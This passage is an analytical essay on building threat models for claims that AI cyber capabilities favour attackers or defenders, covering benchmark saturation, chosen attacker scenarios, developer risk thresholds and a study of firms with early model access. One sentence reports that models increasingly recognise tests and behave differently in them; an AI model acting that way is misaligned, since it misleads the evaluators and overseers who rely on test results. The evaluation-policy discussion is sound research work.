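Threat models often depend on numbers that nobody has. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) asked how many financial firms with at least 1,000 employees suffer AI-enabled attacks each year, and how many of those attacks lead to data breaches. No public source had complete figures. If past attacks on large financial firms are this hard to count, estimates of future attacks on clinics will be less reliable still. Stating those estimates as a precise dollar total can make them look more reliable than they are.

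Leaving the numbers out still involves a guess. Anyone who says that the release in the first example favours defenders because its patch score rose more is assuming that L is below one third. It is better to state the assumption and give a range. With fifty attackers, the loss rises from 24% to 32% if the median installation delay is 20 days, and from 27% to 42% if it is 60 days. The loss also rises for every delay in between, so these users would be worse off wherever in that range the delay falls.

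Threat models also go out of date. When SaferAI's nine models appeared in December 2025, the best score on Cybench was 55%, and an AI that could solve the whole test was still hypothetical. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had ruled Cybench out as an indicator because the best score was about 93%. Attackers' use of AI also changed quickly. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited skills who used an AI coding agent against 17 organisations in a month in early 2025. By November, a Chinese state-sponsored group was using AI for 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign.

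Jackson and colleagues suggest building threat models as Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each box holds a probability that depends on the boxes leading into it. If new evidence shows that staff click on phishing emails more often than before, an analyst can change that probability and recalculate the overall risk without starting again, though someone still has to collect the evidence.

A more serious worry is that people will pick the attacker who suits their conclusion. Zhuo and colleagues, for example, base their case that AI agents favour attackers on a profit-seeking criminal who can tolerate many failures, not on a spy who can't. A company that wants to release a model could do the opposite and describe only customers who install every patch within two days.

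Zhuo and colleagues at least state their assumptions, so readers can try others. The best protection against choosing a convenient scenario is to report several, including the one that fits the conclusion worst. SaferAI's nine scenarios do this for attackers. A claim about balance should also consider different defenders, such as a browser maker that updates its users' browsers automatically and a hospital with equipment it can't restart.

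Jackson and colleagues found that the thresholds at which AI developers promise extra precautions against cyberattacks typically lack specific threat models. OpenAI's threshold for "High" risk mentions "reasonably hardened targets" without specifying the attacker. Meta comes closer, with scenarios such as the complete takeover of a fully patched company network. The review of safety frameworks also criticises one developer's commitment to map the most likely and consequential threat models for not explaining how.

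### Claims that need less

Without a threat model, scores can still show that one model writes better patches than another on the same test, or that exploit scores have doubled within a year. Neither result shows who gains in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that even these comparisons have limits, because a test stops separating models once most of them score near the top, and because models increasingly recognise some tests and behave differently in them.

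*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that evaluators should either assess the risk properly or limit their findings to technical ability and state that the wider risk is outside their scope. The second option takes one sentence, and it would keep policymakers from quoting many scores as claims about balance.

Researchers can also make narrower claims about the real world. Mosk compares the large US firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese technology firms that did not. After the launch, the firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the Chinese firms and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers used within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%.

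That share can fall because firms disclose more flaws. In a second comparison, with large firms outside China, Mosk found no change in the number of flaws that attackers used. The study therefore supports the claim that these firms found and fixed more flaws without an increase in the number attacked, but it doesn't establish that attacks became rarer. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic chose the firms and Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules.

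Even this claim leaves out effects on other defenders. Independent researchers who had previously looked only at the selected firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Companies without access may therefore also have benefited, although they had more reports to deal with.

### What a claim about balance should state

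For the release in the first example, a complete claim might be: "If both sides have the model and fifty attackers each reach 0.1% of systems a day from the day of the fix, more systems will be lost than before wherever the median installation delay exceeds seven days." Someone who disagrees can then say which part is wrong. In general, a claim about balance should state:

- **Comparison:** which models or releases it compares, and the date.
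- **Access:** whether attackers, defenders or both can use the model, and with what restrictions.
- **Attackers:** who they are, how many there are, what they want, how soon they start and what they lose if someone notices them.
- **Defenders:** which organisations they are, how quickly they install fixes, and what monitoring and backups they have.
- **Outcome:** what it counts, such as break-ins, money, deaths or hours offline, and whether a defence that interrupts the service counts as a success.
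- **Range:** the values for which the conclusion holds, and the point at which it reverses.
- **Omissions:** which responses it ignores, such as defenders adopting new tools or attackers moving to other targets.
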